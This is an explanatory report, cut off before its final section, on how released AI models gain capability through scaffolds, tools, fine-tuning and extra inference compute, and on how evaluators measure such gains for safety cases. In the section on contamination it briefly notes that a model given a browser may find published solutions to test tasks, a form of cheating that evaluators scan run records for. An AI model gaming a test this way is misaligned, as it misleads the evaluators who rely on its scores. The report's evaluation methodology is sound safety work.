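# Measuring how much a released AI model improves through scaffolds, fine-tuning and inference compute

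## How a released model can improve without being retrained

A released AI model is one that people outside its developer can use, either through an interface the developer runs or by downloading it. Developers usually test a model before release and report what it can and cannot do. Those findings can go out of date even if nobody trains a new model. Users write better software around the old one, connect it to search engines and programming tools, let it work longer on each problem, or train it a little further on their own data. The resulting system may pass tests that the original failed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated that the extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation spent on the original model. In a summary of that study under the same title,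 the research group Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities of models already in use will improve over time as people find and refine such techniques.

### Training, weights and inference

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the most computation. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning also changes the weights, by training the model further on a much smaller, chosen set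 of data, such as radiology images or worked solutions to programming problems.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The weights don't change, and the model produces its answer token by token. Every token requires computation, so evaluators usually measure inference compute, the computation used during inference, in tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task.

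Bengio and colleagues also distinguish models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system can therefore change a great deal even if its models' weights are frozen, meaning that nobody has altered them since training.

### Where the gains come from

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its initial large training run, at a small fraction of that run's cost. Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Running the model for longer on a task should be a separate category, since developers now rely heavily on it.

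Tools let a model do things that it cannot do with text alone. With a calculator, it doesn't have to do arithmetic unaided, and with a browser, it can look up events more recent than its training data. In one case from the 2023 survey, researchers connected several copies of GPT-4 to a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of several substances, which no language model of any size could have done without tools.

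A prompt is the text a model receives. Adding a few solved examples to it, or asking the model to reason step by step, can raise scores without retraining but uses more tokens.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and prompts and runs it in a loop. In a simple loop, the program sends the model a task, carries out the action the model proposes, such as running a command, then returns the result and asks for the next action. More elaborate scaffolds explore several lines of action and go back to the promising ones. With one of these, LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored the newer GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute as asking the model directly.

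Choosing among answers works because a model that is usually wrong may occasionally be right. The simplest method takes the most common answer out of many. A stronger one uses a verifier, a test, program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. On mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion weights, using a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions, beat a model with 175 billion weights and no verifier.

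Longer runs give the model more tokens for intermediate reasoning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. Because performance can keep rising with the token budget, some evaluators now plot performance against budget as a capability curve instead of reporting a single score.

Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning always changes the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it, but users who access a model through an interface can do so only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

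Some of these gains are broad and others are very narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, while a good working loop helps with planning and error correction in many fields. A gain measured on one set of tasks therefore may not carry over to others.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a scaffold can add so much despite having no intelligence of its own. For example, a model might only be able to list, in each call, the stations one stop from a given station. A program that records the stations reached so far and keeps calling the model can still work out whether any two stations on the network connect, however long the route. Gai proves that repeated calls like these can solve problems that no single pass through a fixed-depth network can solve, provided that a widely believed conjecture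 in complexity theory holds (that the problem class NL is not contained in the class TC⁰). The paper also reports an attempt to reproduce the gain without the scaffold by training a model on records of the scaffold's work. The scaffolded system stayed significantly ahead of the trained model, and closing the gap took a larger trained model, an easier task or longer written reasoning. The experiments used small models and simple scaffolds, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the largest systems, but the mechanism does not depend on scale.

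### Which changes count as post-release gain

People often say a model is "getting better" without saying who changed it or when. Post-release gain is how much a system improves on its tested performance at release because of enhancements made after release. This definition applies to the common cases as follows.

| Change | Who makes it | Post-release gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, tools and scaffold that ship with the first release | Developer, before release | No: part of the starting point |
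| Later fine-tuning, or new tools for the same model | Developer, after release | Yes |
| A newly pre-trained model under the old product name | Developer, after release | No: a new model with its own starting point |
| New scaffolds, prompts, tools or fine-tuned versions | Outsiders, after release | Yes |

The first row limits how far the 2023 survey's results apply to released models. Davidson and colleagues count a technique as an enhancement whether the developer applies it before release or someone else applies it afterwards. Developers now do much of what they measured, such as the fine-tuning that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, before releasing a model.

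Developers' later updates are harder to track from outside. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning and links to databases of recent facts as ordinary maintenance after deployment. A user who sends the same question to the same product in March and October may be using different weights, a different scaffold, or both. Gains with frozen weights are easiest to establish on downloaded models because anyone can check that the weights file has not changed.

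Outsiders' changes to a released model no longer need much human labour. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes instructions that tell one model, the builder, to write a scaffold for another, the target. The builder sees a random 2% of the test material, tries out designs, studies the failures and revises. Its grade depends mainly on the target's average score across four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and secondarily on how few trial evaluations it used.

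Techniques for improving a released model also differ in how long their effects last. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques and classifies each by, among other things, what it changes and for how long. A prompt typed for a single request affects only that request, whereas the same text in a product's standing configuration affects every later answer. Regulators have so far focused more on computation. European Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute for modifications, but Afdideh and colleagues report the objection that some techniques alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation. Epoch AI's survey supports this objection. It puts the one-time cost of every enhancement reviewed below 10% of pre-training,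 so all of them would fall under the Commission's threshold.

### The release baseline

Evaluators measure a gain against a release baseline, which is the model's measured performance at release together with a record of the model version, scaffold, tools and budget that produced it. If the version is not recorded, evaluators cannot tell whether a gain came from a better scaffold or an unannounced update to the weights. A later team also needs to know the scaffold and tools to rerun the original test. Otherwise, it will compare its own system with a score without knowing how that score was produced.

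The inference budget is easy to overlook and can greatly affect a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published evaluation allows about 64,000 tokens per attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 million. They also let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. They warn against comparing their scores directly with published ones, partly for these reasons and partly because they used a subset of the tasks. A usable baseline therefore has to specify the token limit, the number of attempts and the feedback given.

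*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim without these details applies only to the configuration tested. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which differences in elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full ability, mattered much more on certain agentic tasks than differences between model versions. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability an evaluation shows and what better elicitation would show.

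A careless baseline makes capability that was missed at release look like later improvement. Suppose the release test used a poor scaffold although good ones were available that week. A year later somebody runs the model with a good scaffold and the score doubles. The model's users have gained nothing new since release, because the original evaluators missed what it could already do. Counting the doubling as progress would mislead anyone estimating how fast enhancements arrive, since it is a one-off correction and not part of a trend. The distinction may seem unimportant to a regulator, because the old finding was wrong either way.

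### What a failed test can and cannot support

Success on a task shows that a system can do it, but failure shows only that one system did not do it under one set of conditions. Davidson and colleagues advise treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. However, a model trained on the test questions can score above its real ability, and Bengio and colleagues note that systems often do worse in practice than in controlled tests. A score from a sound test is therefore a lower bound on how well the system can do the tested tasks, but not on how useful it is in practice.

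A hypothetical example shows how a model's measured performance can rise after release. A developer tests whether a model can find a hidden flaw in a piece of software and prove it with a working demonstration, and sets the level of concern at 50% of tasks. At release, with a basic scaffold, one attempt per task and 500,000 tokens, the model succeeds 5% of the time, and the developer reports that it cannot do this work. A year later, an outside group downloads the same weights and runs them in a new scaffold it has written, with a debugger and a notes file, which raises success on a single attempt to 20%. The group also makes ten attempts per task and can tell at once whether each one worked by running the demonstration. If the attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

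Only part of that rise is post-release gain. The original evaluators could also have made ten attempts, and on the same assumptions would have reached 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rise from 5% to 40% is therefore an elicitation gap, and the new scaffold accounts for the rest, from 40% to 89%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model fails some of them on every attempt, so repetition usually helps less than this arithmetic suggests. Even a release test with ten attempts would have scored below 50%, and the new scaffold would still have made its conclusion out of date.

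Developers base safety decisions on conclusions like that one. An inability argument holds that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. It forms part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a specific harm, such as a model helping a non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, choose safe exercises that stand in for it, and set the score at which the model would provide real help. The developer must then show that the model stays below that score and that the evaluators did not under-elicit its abilities.

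Even a thorough test covers only the techniques known when it is run. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore makes it an explicit premise that the systems remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". It concedes that a testing team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task, and says developers should either show a safety margin or monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Developers cannot withdraw a model once outsiders hold the weights. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for new enhancements, but admit that some actors have reason to hide theirs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists how to treat post-deployment enhancements among the open questions for inability arguments.

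One remedy is to limit the claim to a fixed period. In a worked case for a fictional company, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits the top-level claim to one coding agent, any updates to it over the next three months, and harm within those three months. Some developers have already had to rely on more than a model's lack of dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

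Whether three months is cautious or reckless depends on how large the gains from enhancements are and how fast they accumulate after release.

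## Expressing a gain as equivalent training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark may be a larger or smaller advance than a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the enhancement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. They chose training compute as the unit because models' general capabilities rise fairly reliably with it.

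### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide to get the gain: CEG = C′/C.

A CEG of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The enhancement may still be less useful overall, because extra pre-training usually helps with many tasks and an enhancement may help with only one. The definition assumes that developers train each model compute-optimally, meaning that they split the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

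Step 3 is the difficult one because it concerns a model that usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ in two ways from published results, without running experiments of their own.

One method sets a lower bound on the CEG by finding a small model with the enhancement that outscores a larger model without it. For example, the 6-billion-weight model beat a 175-billion-weight model with the help of a verifier. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the compute was proportional to size. Davidson and colleagues put the compute ratio at 26, so the CEG must be more than 26. This method is simple, but its results depend on which model sizes the original researchers tested. Google's PaLM models, for instance, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Comparing the two largest gives "more than 9" and comparing the smallest with the largest gives "more than 67",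 however large the real gain was.

The other method fits a curve to the scores of models without the enhancement and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches p*. The simplest curve is log-linear, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b, and an enhancement that adds g points has a CEG of 10^(g/b). Davidson and colleagues used this approach for a verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step, where earlier verifiers had learned only from final answers. The new verifier added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

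### What the 2023 survey found

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many were above 20. The table gives some of the main estimates. The techniques date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the original tests used models such as GPT-3 and PaLM.

| Technique | Estimated CEG | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Compute per answer (multiple of the original) |
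|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | >20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | >13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | >26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | >9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
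| LATS scaffold | >10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | >26 on mathematical word problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science benchmarks, >67 on harder mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning to follow instructions | >3,900 on human preference, none on many other benchmarks | about 0.3% | 1 |

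Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, with Minerva the main exception. Inference compute varied much more. Several techniques added none per answer, but the verifier multiplied it by 200. CEG doesn't account for this, so a scaffold equivalent to ten times the training compute gets the same score whether it doubles the compute per answer or raises it 80-fold.

The gains from a single technique also varied greatly between benchmarks. Toolformer improved performance in mathematics more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, but it did not significantly improve translation, even though it could call a translation system. A single CEG for "tool use" would therefore mean very little.

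### When a small gain looks enormous

The formula 10^(g/b) depends as much on b, the number of points that tenfold training compute adds, as on g, the gain from the enhancement. If tenfold compute adds 20 points on a benchmark, an enhancement that adds 10 points is worth 10^(10/20), or about 3.2 times the compute. If tenfold compute adds only 5 points on another benchmark, the same 10-point gain is worth 10^(10/5), or 100 times the compute. The second figure is larger because extra training helps less on that benchmark, not because the enhancement helps more.

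Real benchmarks differ in this way too. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that ten times the training compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, once models are large enough to do better than guessing. It adds about 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, with much more scatter. At those rates, a 10-point gain is equivalent to about 6.8 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 3.9 times on MATH Level 5.

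The same effect explains an extreme estimate in the survey. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, and its developers also had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues used the log-linear method to estimate that the two techniques together were equivalent to 1,200,000 times as much training compute on the MATH benchmark, but only 6 and 12 times as much on two easier benchmarks. A factor of 1,200,000 is about 10^6.1, so the gain on MATH must have been about six times the gain from tenfold compute. If tenfold compute adds only 5 points, a gain of about 30 points would be equivalent to about a million times as much compute.

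Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect, very likely correctly, that a straight line is the wrong model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the usual relationship between compute and scores as roughly S-shaped. Scores barely move while a benchmark is too hard, then rise quickly, then level off near the top. A line fitted to the flat early part misses the steep rise that follows, so it greatly overstates how much compute the unenhanced model would need. The lower-bound method avoids this problem because it doesn't extrapolate. For the fine-tuning alone, it gives more than 67 on MATH, while the log-linear method gives 1,700.

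CEG is meaningless if extra compute doesn't help at all. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that it could even be infinite on a benchmark where larger models do worse. It can also be misleadingly low. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, a model with 175 billion weights scored below one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards. Davidson and colleagues' formula then gave chain of thought a CEG of 0.05, which would normally mean that it was very harmful, even though it had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

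### Other things that change the number

Many of the models in the survey were not compute-optimal. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have. This made extra training compute look less effective than it was, which inflated the CEG. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought using models that were probably better trained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 9 or more on many benchmarks before. Part of the drop may be because the new benchmarks involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

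"Optimal" has since become harder to define. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers training and repeated sampling together. If a model will attempt each question many times, the best use of a fixed budget is to train a smaller model on more text than the standard rule recommends. Developers seem to be moving in that direction. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that models are shrinking relative to the standard optimum by a factor of about 0.58 a year. The right comparison for an enhanced model therefore depends on how people will use it, which the original definition did not include.

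CEG can also change with scale, in which case two reasonable definitions give different answers. Suppose an unenhanced model scores 40% and gains 20 points from every tenfold increase in compute. With the enhancement, it scores 50% and gains 30 points per tenfold increase. The unenhanced model needs 3.2 times the compute (10^(10/20)) to reach 50%. A developer who only wants to reach 40% can use the enhancement and train with 2.2 times less compute (10^(10/30)). Davidson and colleagues use the first definition, extra compute needed, but accept that the second, compute saved, is equally valid.

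In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure CEG as compute saved and treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. They studied training from scratch rather than later improvements, but their experiments show how much scale can matter. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly undemanding level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. Several other improvements had much the same effect at every scale tested, so a constant CEG is sometimes a fair assumption.

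The evidence is mixed on whether post-training enhancements help larger models more. Chain of thought usually did, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. But Lifland and colleagues cite a statement from OpenAI that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also cites a finding that post-training gains can level off as developers scale up both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A multiplier from a model with 6 billion weights may therefore not hold for a much larger one.

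Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well. They are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model, which a CEG estimate requires, if it is flattering. Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for this by reducing each CEG to a value for an "average task". WebGPT's browser mostly helps with answering questions, so they multiplied its CEG of 20 on that task by two-fifths to get 8. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc, and the arithmetic is hard to defend. A useless technique has a CEG of 1, and multiplying that by two-fifths would suggest that it does harm. If WebGPT has a CEG of 20 on two tasks out of five and 1 on the rest, averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

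Finally, CEG doesn't work for tasks that no model can attempt without the right software, such as controlling a laboratory robot. Lifland and colleagues note that a future GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another, since both can attempt the task.

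### Which old multipliers still apply

Many of the gains in the 2023 survey are now part of a new model's release baseline, so adding them would count them twice.

The clearest case is InstructGPT, whose CEG of more than 3,900 came from turning a model that continued text into one that followed instructions. A model that already follows instructions cannot make that gain again. Davidson and colleagues considered the figure too optimistic even at the time, because it was based on human preference, which the fine-tuning had directly optimised. Chain-of-thought prompting also has less to offer newer models. Its CEG was already below 2 on most of the benchmarks in the recalculation, and a model that reasons at length by default has even less to gain from being asked to think step by step.

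The gain from a tool depends on the tool and on what the model already has. The estimates for WebGPT and Toolformer compare a model with tools to one without, so they don't apply to a model that ships with a browser and a calculator. A new tool could still add a great deal, especially if it gives the model access to a private database or specialised equipment. Gains from fine-tuning also depend on what the model has already been trained on. Developers now train heavily on mathematics, so another gain like Minerva's is unlikely there, but one may still be possible in a field they have neglected.

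Sampling many answers and choosing the best can still be used with any model, because it happens during use. But the figure of 26 can't be carried over, because it came from comparing a verifier with a single answer from a model that did not reason at length. Improvements on an existing technique also tend to look smaller than the original gain. The verifier that learned from each reasoning step was worth about 8 times the compute relative to an older verifier, and its gain would have looked much larger compared with a model that had no verifier.

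The low one-time costs may be out of date, at least for developers. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that compute for reasoning training would catch up with the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it did between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Reasoning training on that scale would no longer count as a post-training enhancement, because it would cost more than a small fraction of the initial training. Outsiders can still write a scaffold or fine-tune a downloaded model cheaply.

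### The tenfold estimate for reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla gives a more recent CEG estimate, writing that a non-reasoning model of similar scale would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on certain benchmarks. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which presents it with much more uncertainty.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Dividing that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI considers o1's likely predecessor, gave a CEG of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's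 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

The pairs are partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed which model it built o1 or o3 on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. The fitted curve also mixes the effect of extra compute with that of other pre-training improvements over the same period. Epoch AI notes that crediting those other improvements to compute could make the estimate too low.

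The tenfold figure also combines two changes, because reasoning models have had extra training and use more tokens on each question. Users could turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI was able to separate the two and found that they contributed about equally. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each. Extended thinking increased the number of output tokens by 10 to 20 times, so only the gain from training comes without a much higher cost per answer.

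The result also varies between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG was four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the wider set of benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable rough figure for mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, but not for AI tasks in general.

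The work of Ho and colleagues offers a rough check. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and estimated how that score rises with training compute, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on their scale and o1, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.28. The relationship they fitted is

capability = k · ln(compute) + b,

so a difference of 0.51 corresponds to a factor of e^(0.51/k) in compute. With their average k of 0.168, the step from GPT-4o to o1 is worth about 21 times the compute. The three Llama generations separately give k = 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, which translate into factors of about 13, 17 and 70. These figures are higher than Epoch AI's central estimate but lie inside its range. The spread is a warning about precision, since the capability scores are identical in every case and only the assumed benefit of compute changes.

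The kind of training compute the multiplier refers to also matters. Epoch AI's estimate is in units of pre-training compute. Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI's reasoning models typically needed 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A developer who used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning should not expect the improvement that a CEG of 10 describes.

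A newer paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), avoids some of these problems by comparing model variants with a baseline trained in the same experiment, so nobody has to guess at undisclosed compute. The researchers fit a curve to the baseline's prediction error during training and find the step at which the baseline would reach a variant's error. They divide that step number by the total number of steps in the baseline's training to get a "compute ratio". However, the method needs a measure of prediction error on text, and an evaluator testing a scaffold usually has only a record of which tasks it completed.

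### Choosing a unit

Several other units avoid at least some of CEG's weaknesses. Each suits a different question.

| Unit | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Checking whether a model has crossed a set score | Ten points mean different things on different benchmarks |
| Log-odds | Comparing gains near the top or bottom of one benchmark | Breaks down at 0% and 100% |
| Time horizon | Describing how long a task a system can complete | Needs tasks with known human completion times |
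| Cost at fixed performance | Showing who can afford a capability | Mixes better methods with cheaper hardware |
| Composite index | Comparing general ability over several years | Hides narrow gains |
| CEG | Comparing an enhancement with a larger training run | Depends on how much extra compute helps |

Percentage points are the easiest to check and need no model of how scores rise with compute. They are the natural choice if a developer has said in advance that a certain score would cause concern. They can mislead near the ends of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller in points than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it halves the number of failures.

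Log-odds account for this. They are the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). The rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.41 and the rise from 90% to 95% adds about 0.75, so the second is larger on this scale. Ho and colleagues' model of benchmark scores gives a reason to prefer this scale, because in that model log-odds increase linearly with capability. The slope differs between benchmarks, however, so log-odds from two benchmarks are still not directly comparable. Ho and colleagues also note that guessing can keep scores above 0% and faulty questions can keep them below 100%. Either would distort log-odds near those limits.

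A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It is easier to picture than a multiple of training compute, and it works for scaffolds because it doesn't require a bare model to attempt the task. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). Their formula predicts that the step from GPT-4o to o1 multiplies the time horizon by about 6.6. Like a benchmark score, a time horizon depends on the token budget.

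Cost at fixed performance is the money or compute a system needs to reach a given score. Of these units, only this one counts reaching the same result with less money or compute as progress, which matters if the concern is how many people could afford to misuse a model. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how fast the cost of running a composite set of tests was falling for models above given scores. The median was 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold, but it dropped to 27-fold when one unusual group was removed, so the rate is very uncertain. The estimate also follows the cheapest model available at each date, so it does not isolate the gain for one released model. To measure that gain, an evaluator would have to keep the weights and hardware prices fixed and compare the cost of reaching the same score with the old and new scaffolds.

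Composite indices are useful over longer periods, when individual benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models. The public version of Ho and colleagues' scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* explains. An index is less suitable for measuring a single enhancement. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so testing a new scaffold would take at least four, and a tool that doubled the score on one of them might barely change the index. Many of the underlying scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

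CEG is still useful for roughly comparing an enhancement with a larger training run. It also lets forecasters combine enhancements with other sources of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, adds them to growth in computing power and improvements in training algorithms to estimate the total growth in "effective" compute. Any errors in the CEG estimates carry over into that total.

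Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend tracking raw performance instead when measuring how a particular model's capabilities change after release. METR (2024) took this approach in an early study of post-training gains, which it measured directly as changes in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's performance on a set of agent tasks. Evaluators who also want a CEG should publish the raw scores and the curve they used for the conversion, so that others can recalculate the multiplier when better data on unenhanced models become available.

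## Isolating the cause of a gain in a controlled experiment

A gain is the difference between two scores, and that difference can have several causes. Suppose a team reports that its new scaffold raised a model's score from 30% to 38%. The scaffold may be responsible, but the team may also have allowed more tokens, read the test tasks while writing the scaffold, or had a lucky run. A controlled experiment tests one explanation by holding everything else constant and measuring how much the scores vary by chance.

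### Holding everything else constant

Evaluators should first fix the model version, using either a downloaded weights file or a dated version from the developer. Providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they compress its weights or limit how much text it can read at once, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. If a team runs the old scaffold through one provider in March and the new one through another in June, it can't tell whether a gain came from the scaffold or from a difference in how the model was served. It is safer to use one provider and alternate between the two scaffolds over the same days.

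Both scaffolds also need the same tasks, scoring and token budget. A scaffold that drafts eight possible actions at every step and keeps the best one uses far more tokens per step than a scaffold that drafts one. If evaluators cap the number of steps instead of total tokens, they will credit the first scaffold with a gain that comes partly from extra compute.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised its own experiments in 2025. Under the checklist behind AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers set an appropriate baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should choose the analysis before they see the results, because a team that can pick among several afterwards will often find one that favours its method. AISI researchers also report negative results, mainly to save colleagues from repeating failed work.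 Reporting them also matters because the average published gain will be too high if teams publish only their successes.

Evaluators can check the whole set-up with little effort by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind in its method, which is adapted from an earlier one by Kaplan. Kaplan's method also used positive controls, which are comparisons where the experimenters know that a real difference exists. If identical configurations often appear to differ, or the test misses a known difference, evaluators should fix the experiment before they use it on a new scaffold.

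### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

People improve a scaffold by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. If the final score comes from the same tasks, it will include gains from fixes that work only on those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation only.

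These percentages suit large benchmarks better than small ones. With 200 tasks, they leave only 40 to 60 for the final score, enough to detect only a very large gain. NAAIMES calls them a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the tasks. An evaluator with 200 tasks may do better to tune on 50 and score on the other 150.

METR's elicitation guidelines class a failure as spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the instructions, or the model might submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Evaluators may fix these failures even on test tasks, or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these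 on the development tasks but must not correct them on the test tasks. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. Evaluators can either fix such failures during the test or work on them beforehand and leave them uncorrected during the test.

METR wrote these rules to avoid underestimating models. It called them informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. A comparison also requires that every repair apply to both scaffolds. If a team repairs crashes only in its new scaffold, part of the resulting gain will come from the extra repair work.

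Contamination, where a model has seen the test tasks or their solutions during training, can distort a gain in either direction. If the original weights contain the answers, the model may pass with either scaffold, so the better one shows no advantage. If the contamination comes from new fine-tuning data, it affects only the enhanced model and looks like progress. Adding a browser can have the same effect if the model uses it to find published solutions. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access where a task doesn't need it, and using language models to scan the records of each run for cheating. METR advises against excluding a task just because the model did unusually well on it. Evaluators should look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied verbatim from a known solution.

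### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 separately from METR's own. The models are long out of date, but the experiment's design and difficulties are still instructive.

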